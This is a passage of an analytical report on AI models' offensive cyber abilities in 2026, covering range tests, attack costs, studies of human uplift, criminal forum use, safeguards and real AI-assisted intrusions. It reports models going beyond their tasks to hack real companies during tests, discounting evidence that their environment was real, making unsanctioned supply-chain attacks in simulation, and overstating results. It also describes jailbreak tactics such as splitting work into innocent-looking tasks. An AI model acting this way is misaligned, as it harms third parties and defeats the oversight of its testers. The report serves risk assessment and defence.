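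Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

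Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months of work that went into building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against a different one.

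AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This behaviour is relevant to the "Critical" rating, the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second criterion. We can't tell from a single simulated network whether they meet the first.

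The security company Irregular also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also asked the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, but neither solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite".

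In May 2025 the UK NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It responded to the new results with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency had reviewed the range's design, so its response is not independent confirmation that the test was good.

### Why small improvements matter in a long attack

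Suppose an attack has n steps, the model completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent:

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

For an attack with 32 steps:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Someone testing the model on single steps might hardly notice an improvement from 95% to 99%, but that improvement makes the whole attack almost four times as likely to succeed. A model can therefore go from usually failing a range to usually completing it without a large change in its underlying skill.

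The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, which is rarely true. A model that always succeeds at 31 steps and has a 19% chance at the other one also completes 19% of its attacks, but it can only raise that rate by getting better at the one hard step. The results for Opus 4.6 hint at an obstacle of this kind. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs, and at a 22% success rate that would happen less than 10% of the time.

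Models can also try again after a failure. If a model gets one independent second attempt at each step, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. In practice, second attempts are not fully independent. A model that has misunderstood how a system works may repeat its mistake on every attempt. It may instead find another route that avoids the difficult step.

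### The effect of more computing

A bigger token budget lets a model make more attempts and explore more routes. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. A model may therefore fail a run only because its budget ran out.

AISI found the same effect in shorter, self-contained tasks, which it limits to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

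AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year.

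Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell by how much, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. The trend is also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. But data from METR, a non-profit that measures models' ability to write software, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

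More computing costs more money, and an attacker also pays for failed runs. If a model completes three runs in ten, the attacker pays for more than three runs, on average, for each success. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed runs on Zero Energy, but the price of a successful run can leave out much of the work around it. In one AISI case study, a frontier model combined five steps to find a way for an ordinary user of a cloud system to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. The model used less than £150 in tokens, but the whole project used nearly £1,000.

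An attack costing a few hundred dollars could easily be worthwhile even against a target as small as the freight company.

### What the ranges leave out

A configuration mistake gave the Astra models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break in from outside. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after the attacker has gained access. AISI's results are therefore much better evidence that models can take over a network from inside than that they can get into one. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

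A foothold can save an attacker a lot of work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave the next attacker a similar advantage.

The ranges also had no security staff. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alerts.

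The length of an attack can also help defenders, because each step is another chance to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, and the steps are independent, they will notice at least one about 81% of the time. Repeated attempts give them more chances. An attacker who tries to stay hidden may have to work more slowly and give up some of the routes that worked on the range.

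Defenders also have to respond in time. If an attack on the freight company began at 6 pm on a Friday and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, it would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. The company's only IT manager might not see the alerts until Monday. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a company like this, but it is much less realistic for a bank whose staff watch its network all night.

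RAND recommends testing models against active defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy included neither. Irregular's tests come a little closer to RAND's recommendation because they include short tasks on evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short tasks at least once, but these also covered network attacks and software flaws, and solving a short task once is much easier than staying hidden throughout an attack.

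Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to attack; for example, they could not deceive an employee.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results show what the models can do, but an ordinary customer who asked for the same attack should encounter refusals and filters. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users.

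Some of these limits make the test easier than a real attack, and others may make it harder. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do better with more computing power or a better harness. That is a reasonable description of their ability on this range, but it doesn't mean they would do at least as well against a defended company.

### When tests reached real systems

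Several accidents in 2026 are better evidence that models can get into real networks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during security tests over the summer.

The OpenAI case became public in July. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that an AI system trained to look for security weaknesses had, on its own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

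Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

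Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported that a Meta model entered another company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

AISI also had an incident, in which AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people in a small number of runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. The changes include tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. The models had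 no internet access during the Zero Energy test.

These incidents are valuable evidence because the targets were real systems rather than tests, and nobody had accidentally given the models a foothold. But in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents therefore show that models can enter poorly protected systems, and are weaker evidence about whether they could enter well-protected ones.

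We also can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because companies report the break-ins but not all the failed attempts. To learn how models fare against defenders, we would need to know who was monitoring each network and how quickly they noticed the intrusion.

After the incidents, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. Another AI system simulated everything the model encountered, so its attacks could not harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is evidence of what the model will attempt when its cyber filters are off, but it doesn't show that the attacks would have worked on real systems.

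No criminal or spy directed the model in any of these break-ins. But people had already directed Claude to break into networks in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

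## Who can get these abilities, and how much skill do they still need?

AISI's staff set up the test network, chose the target and ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A gang attacking the freight company would not have that help, so it would need some skill, some money and access to a capable model. Money is now the smallest obstacle, since a successful simulated attack can cost about $42. Developers restrict access to their strongest models, but models that anyone can download have been matching them four to seven months later. Attackers still need skill, but few experiments have measured how much.

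### Do novices or experts gain more?

Some people expect AI mainly to turn novices into capable attackers, and others expect it mainly to increase what experts can do. Both can be right, depending on whether one measures the proportional gain or the number of added break-ins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model takes a novice from one break-in a month to four, and an expert from 10 to 20. The novice improves more in proportion, but the expert adds ten break-ins a month to the novice's three.

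A good experiment would give novices and experts the same attack tasks, with and without a model. Controlled studies of such tasks are rare, and none of those described here compares all four groups. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which analyses data from a security competition, says it is still unclear how much models improve people's performance on security tasks.

In the most informative experiment so far, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a network's weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use an AI coding tool running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. The researchers scored each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point for minor information to eight for complete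 control of a machine.

| Result | 20 people with the model | 20 people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| People who got results on internal machines | 13 | 3 |
| People who strayed outside the authorised targets | 15 | 2 |

With the model's help, the average score was about 2.5 times as high, and more than four times as many people got into the internal network. Because the groups were so small, the true increase in the share who got in could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percentage points.

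The gain was probably largest for people who would otherwise have done badly. Half of those without the model scored 13 or less, but the best of them outscored everyone who had it. The three people who got inside without the model found weaknesses on eight machines on average, as many as the 13 who got inside with it. But this is only indirect evidence about novices, because an average over all the pairs doesn't show whether less experienced people gained more. Everyone in the study also broke into the outer part of the network, so few can have been complete beginners.

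Yu and colleagues also ran the model once without a person. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never reached the internal network. People seem to have added nothing to the score, but they seem to have been needed to get inside. One run is weak evidence, though, because even if the model alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people using it, it would still fail 35% of the time.

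In the records, all 20 people began by handing the whole task to the model. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes per person. They told the model what to do next in nearly half of these interventions and corrected an error in only 40. They intervened most often after the first break-in, when they had to decide which machine or route to pursue. Those decisions take judgement about networks, but less of the detailed technical knowledge that attackers used to need.

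People using the model also made 505 attempts against systems outside the authorised targets, compared with eight by those without it. Criminals have no authorised targets, but a model that tries to attack unintended systems on a network could reveal their presence.

Other studies offer only limited evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice through a series of hacking challenges and found that AI made it easier to get started and choose a strategy. It compared the novice with people who had attempted a national competition, which is a much weaker comparison than random assignment. Yu and colleagues review related work in which the benefit of using a model to take software apart varied with the user's expertise, and unreliable answers could cancel it out. Larger experiments are feasible. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which studied developers repairing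 vulnerabilities with and without a model, calculated that it needed 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect.

In April 2026 ASD concluded from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview that expert users were still important. The model often got stuck when a network was divided into separate parts, particularly when office computers were separated from industrial equipment, and needed further guidance. That evidence is out of date for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a harder network without help. But Yu's participants, who used a cheaper model, still had to guide it. An attacker with a weaker model probably needs more skill to get the same result.

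### What ordinary criminals use

Criminals' own discussions show what they choose to do with a model, not just what experiments show people could do. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of underground forum posts. They gathered 97,895 threads that contained AI-related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

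Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier. Experienced programmers used models to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had once used search engines and reference sheets. Novices complained that they could not tell what was wrong when the code failed. Most novices had a better option, because forums are full of ready-made scripts and tools that work. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

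Models designed for crime also disappointed. Sellers had advertised several since 2023, but forum users mostly discussed getting free access or speculated about the future. People who claimed to have developed one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Forum users adopted AI most successfully in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

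In 2026 many forum users started using Claude for coding, as programmers elsewhere did. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and newcomers still struggled. The NCSC forecast in 2025 that skilled criminals would package AI tools and sell them as a service, which would help novices "from a low base". Hughes and colleagues found no serious tools of this kind for sale, although some sellers advertised simple products they had written with AI.

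*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found a similar pattern on Dread, a dark web forum. It divided discussions of fraud into six stages. In the two stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money, only eight of more than 1,000 entries involved AI. Most discussion of AI was about acquiring tools and skills. The study concluded that its evidence only partly supports the claim that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime.

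Forum posts could miss important uses, because a gang with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums advertise anything that might attract customers, so a method that turned novices into hackers would probably have appeared. This argument is persuasive for the forums, but state-backed hackers and organised gangs mostly work elsewhere. The data also end in July 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK NCSC has reported since September.

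### What an attempt costs

The published costs cover different tasks, so they give a sense of scale but are not a ranking of models.

| Task | Model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |
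| Taking over Zero Energy, median run | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| Taking over Zero Energy, median run | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| A successful attack on one of AISI's newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | About $42 |
| A working attack on Firefox, based on published fixes | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | About $1,000 |

The first three figures are prices for an attempt and come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones within its budget, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the $42 figure, which is the price of a success. The Firefox figure comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

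Comparing models on tasks that both can do is a better way to measure the trend. AISI found that on short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its own costs may have differed.

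Computing is only part of what an attacker pays. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that someone who downloads a model saves the developer's fees but has to pay for computers, engineering and checking the results. A simple formula puts these together:

cost per success = (r + h) ÷ p + F ÷ n

Here r is the computing cost of one attempt, h is the cost of its human work, and p is its chance of success. F is the cost of setting up the system, which the gang spreads over n successful attacks.

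Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt takes $50 of someone's time. Before set-up costs, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time works out at $1,020 per success. A model that costs $40 per attempt and succeeds half the time works out at $180. The model that is cheaper per attempt is therefore more than five times as expensive per success. If building the system costs $20,000, that adds $2,000 per success for a gang that succeeds ten times, but $20 for one that succeeds a thousand times.

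In April, ASD wrote that the computing needed to run a frontier-level system might be out of reach for most individuals, but that this was changing rapidly. At the prices AISI now reports, a gang is likely to spend more on skilled labour and a reliable system than on computing.

### How developers restrict access

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also limit the release, which is the strictest approach. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI has a comparable project called Daybreak, and also offers its more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users.

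Another option is to let everyone use a strong model but handle dangerous requests differently. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This reduces the help given to requests that look like attacks while keeping the full model available for ordinary programming questions.

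Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the US government ordered a restriction on access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. Martin describes the order as coming amid concern in Washington about models that can hack.

Such an order also affects defenders in other countries, who may depend on an American model to find flaws in their own systems. ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors have since advised boards to treat foreign control of their AI suppliers as a cyber risk. Their guidance does not mention the US order, according to iTnews.

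### How well the restrictions hold

Safeguards seem to slow down ordinary criminals. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, became harder to find after late 2024 and usually worked for only days or a week. Forum users grew frustrated, and many turned to older open-weight models that they considered slower and much less useful. A safeguard can do some good even if a determined person can get past it, because a criminal business needs methods that keep working.

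Account bans are easier to get around. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help evading bans. By 2026, though, many sellers offering cheap access to Claude were scamming their customers.

The strength of safeguards also varies between developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison. Resisting simple techniques also does not prove that a model would resist a skilled and patient attacker. But government testers have found similar weaknesses in models from Moonshot, another Chinese developer.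 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because attackers and people investigating an attack may make the same request. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Yu and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model for their experiment partly because it would help with authorised testing without frequent interruptions. Verified access is meant to solve this problem, but a small company may not have been approved by the time it is attacked.

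None of these controls works reliably on an open-weight model, because its developer cannot supervise downloaded copies or make anyone install a fix. Users can often train the model to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which makes it harder for casual users to find. But people who already have a copy can keep and share it.

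### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight one matches, then comparing their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks by AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
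| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new AISI ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The third estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. The newest is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released the weights a month after the model, so people waited about five months for a copy they could run themselves. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July.

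How far a model trails the strongest closed models depends on the skill tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, tested Kimi K3 in July. The model completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. But when asked to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

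Within weeks of Kimi K3's poor result, another open-weight model could build serious browser exploits. GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox in tests by Ament and colleagues. The two models were given different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't directly measure improvement.

Long attacks may remain harder. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved some complete attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could do at the end of 2025. Irregular thought the remaining gap was due less to a lack of cyber security knowledge than to trouble staying reliable through a long operation and recovering from setbacks. A skilled person could make up for some of these weaknesses, as the participants in Yu's experiment did.

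The lag between models also differs from the lag between frontier models and attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes when a comparable open-weight model is released from when attackers switch to it and when they carry out an attack with it. Defenders get longer than four to seven months if criminals are slow to adopt a new model, and less time, or none, if attackers gain access to the closed model itself through a stolen account or a failure of its safeguards.

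In April, ASD warned that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would lag the frontier by "many months". It cited researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with inexpensive open-weight models, although in the best-known test they had given the models the relevant code. For complete attacks, the warning went somewhat further than the evidence supports, because every later estimate found a lag of at least four months. It was still sound advice for planning, since the estimates all have a margin of error, attackers don't have to use open-weight models, and four months is a short time to repair old systems.

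People were using GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. This projection rests on a handful of comparisons, and AISI cautioned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the recent jumps made by frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since caught up with Mythos 5, but neither could complete the hardest range on which AISI compared them.

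## What have real attackers done with AI, and has the number of attacks risen?

Attackers have used AI to break into hundreds of systems, and in some of the best-documented cases the model did most of the technical work. It is much less clear whether this has led to more successful attacks. Australia's cyber agency responded to 22% more incidents in the year to June 2026, while the UK's handled 21% fewer in the year to August. Neither count separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

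### The best documented cases

Most public accounts come from companies that saw one part of an attack. For example, Anthropic could read what attackers typed into Claude, and Amazon found files a criminal had left exposed on a server. The table lists the main cases up to May 2026.

| Case and suspected attacker | What the model did | What people did | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025: the Russian state group APT28 | Wrote commands for searching infected computers | Built the malicious software and sent the phishing emails | Ukrainian officials, number unpublished |
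| Extortion, August 2025: an unidentified criminal | Found targets, stole passwords, moved through networks and drafted demands | Set the methods and directed the work | At least 17 organisations |
| Espionage, November 2025: a Chinese state-sponsored group | 80% to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | About 30 targets, a few of them breached |
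| Firewalls, February 2026: a Russian-speaking criminal or small group | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Ran the operation and chose which victims to pursue | More than 600 devices |
| Mexican government, February 2026: an unidentified person | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and ran code | Wrote the prompts and argued with refusals | Several public bodies, some of which deny it |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026: a criminal group | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit | Planned a mass attack | None known |

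Anthropic reported the extortion case in August 2025. The criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish their files rather than encrypt them. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Carlini and colleagues had worried about this kind of tailored extortion earlier that year. Anthropic published the demands but no record of payments, so the case is better evidence that attackers use AI than that victims lost money.

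The espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and made public in November, needed less human direction. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing authorised security testing. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, such as approving the move from studying a target to attacking it. The Wall Street Journal reported that as many as four of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded. Claude overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output.

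The best evidence about a less skilled attacker comes from Amazon. CJ Moses, the company's security chief, wrote that someone had got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker guessed weak passwords on login pages that were open to the internet and had no second login step, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Guessing passwords at scale doesn't require AI, but the attacker also used commercial models to write tools and plan routes through the networks behind the firewalls. At several organisations the attacker stole the whole database of passwords and targeted the backups, which often precedes ransomware.

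According to the attacker's notes, attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks repeatedly failed. When a network was well protected, the attacker moved on to another one. Amazon judged that AI had let someone with limited skill work on a scale that would once have needed a larger team. A separate security blog, Cyber and Ramen, examined an exposed server from the same campaign and found signs that the attacker had used both Claude and DeepSeek.

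The damage in the Mexican case is disputed, despite detailed records. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, told Bloomberg that it had found a hacker's conversations with Claude. By its account, Claude first objected to some requests and then complied, and the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of government data. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. But Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach. The conversations are good evidence of what the hacker asked for, but they don't prove that an attack worked, because a model can wrongly report success.

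The malicious software LameHug certainly used AI, but the AI probably made little difference. Ukraine's government computer emergency team captured the software and found written instructions inside it. As it ran, the software sent these instructions to an open-weight model hosted online, which returned commands for collecting files. The programmers could have written the same commands into the software themselves. Generating them afresh might help the software avoid detection, but it also made the software depend on an outside service.

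### Zero-days attributed to AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit got around the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the tool's developers and thought it might have prevented a mass attack.

Google inferred the model's role from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model seemed to have made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google thought the model had probably helped with both, and did not believe the model was Gemini.

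In November 2026, Google reported an apparently fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers. People still had to build the system and decide to use it, but if Google is right, attackers can now do without the handful of human decisions that the 2025 espionage campaign needed. The PHP2Shell campaign that Dream found in October also suggests that attackers are using AI for more than research and phishing.

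### Should we believe the companies?

Anthropic's espionage report drew the most criticism. It contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other defenders can search for. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that defenders could do little with the report, especially as the attackers had mostly used well-known tools. Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

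Other critics doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, another security researcher, asked why attackers could get such obedient and reliable work from models when ordinary users could not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and that it polices them well. Meta also had an interest, because it had released open-weight models.

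Some of these objections are less convincing now. Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, but AISI has since watched models take over whole simulated networks without help. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible, although it doesn't confirm what happened in those particular intrusions. Anthropic also volunteered that Claude had invented results, which would be an odd admission if the report were meant as advertising. And a company may have good reasons to withhold details, because other attackers could learn from the prompts and victims may not want to be named.

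The lack of indicators is still a weakness, because outsiders can't check who the attackers were or how much they achieved. Amazon's account is stronger on this point because other people examined some of the same material.

The figure of 80% to 90% also doesn't measure how much human work the model replaced, because it is a share of actions. Suppose an intrusion involves 1,000 actions, and a model carries out 900 of them. The model replaced very little human work if 800 of those were routine probes that an ordinary script could have sent, but a lot if they included judgements that used to take an expert all week. Anthropic published no comparison with a similar campaign run without AI.

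### What Australia's totals show

We can't judge from case reports whether attacks are becoming more common, because companies choose which cases to publish. National statistics are broader. In the foreword to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, the defence minister, Richard Marles, called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" over the past year.

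The figures below come mainly from Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). The earlier total for cybercrime reports comes from the Australian Department of Defence's *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025).

| Measure | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents ASD responded to | 1,253 | 1,524 | +22% |
| Against federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 | +25% |
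| Against state governments, research bodies, large organisations or supply chains | 352 | 383 | +9% |
| Against national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 | −54% |
| All other incidents, by subtraction | 390 | 542 | +39% |
| Cybercrime reports from the public | 84,700 | 82,000 | −3% |

The number of incidents rose by 271, but cybercrime reports fell slightly, and incidents affecting the most sensitive systems fell by more than half. None of the 1,524 incidents cut off an essential system, and ASD classed 40 of them as extensive.

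The fall from 50 to 23 is probably too large to be due to chance, if the incidents were independent. It could mean that these systems are better protected, attackers are hiding better, or ASD now classifies some incidents differently. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made every kind of attack more successful.

The largest proportional rise was among "all other incidents", which presumably affected mostly smaller organisations and individuals. This could be because AI mainly helped opportunists like the one Amazon described, who gave up on well-protected networks, or because smaller organisations had become more willing to call ASD.

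Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that ASD thought the overall increase "likely" reflected better awareness and a better reporting culture. ASD also acknowledged that AI had not introduced new threats. It warned that defenders who once had months to patch now have days or hours, but gave no data linking the change to AI.

A simple formula shows why a rise in incidents is hard to interpret:

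recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share reported

If each of the four factors grows by 5%, recorded incidents grow by 21.6% (1.05⁴ − 1), which happens to match the Australian increase. AI could raise the first two factors, while better monitoring and more willingness to report would raise the other two, so we can't tell from the total alone which factors grew.

The share of incidents that victims report could still change a lot. According to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, only 35% of federal bodies reported at least half of their incidents to ASD in 2024–25, up from 32% a year earlier. Publicity can also prompt reports. In August 2025 an Australian bank told ASD that callers had impersonated an employee to its help desk, but only after seeing news of similar attacks. Heavy coverage of AI attacks could therefore increase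 the number of reports even if attackers were doing nothing new.

Incidents were already rising before the strongest models arrived. The Australian Department of Defence announced that ASD had recorded an 11% increase in 2024–25. The growth rate roughly doubled in 2025–26, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than three months before that reporting year ended. Nearly all the AI-related incidents in the 2025–26 total must therefore have involved weaker models.

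Marles could still be right that AI was the year's most important development, because vendors were finding far more flaws and agencies were changing their advice. But the totals don't support his claim that attackers used AI to exploit flaws at unprecedented scale.

### Why more warnings don't always mean more attacks

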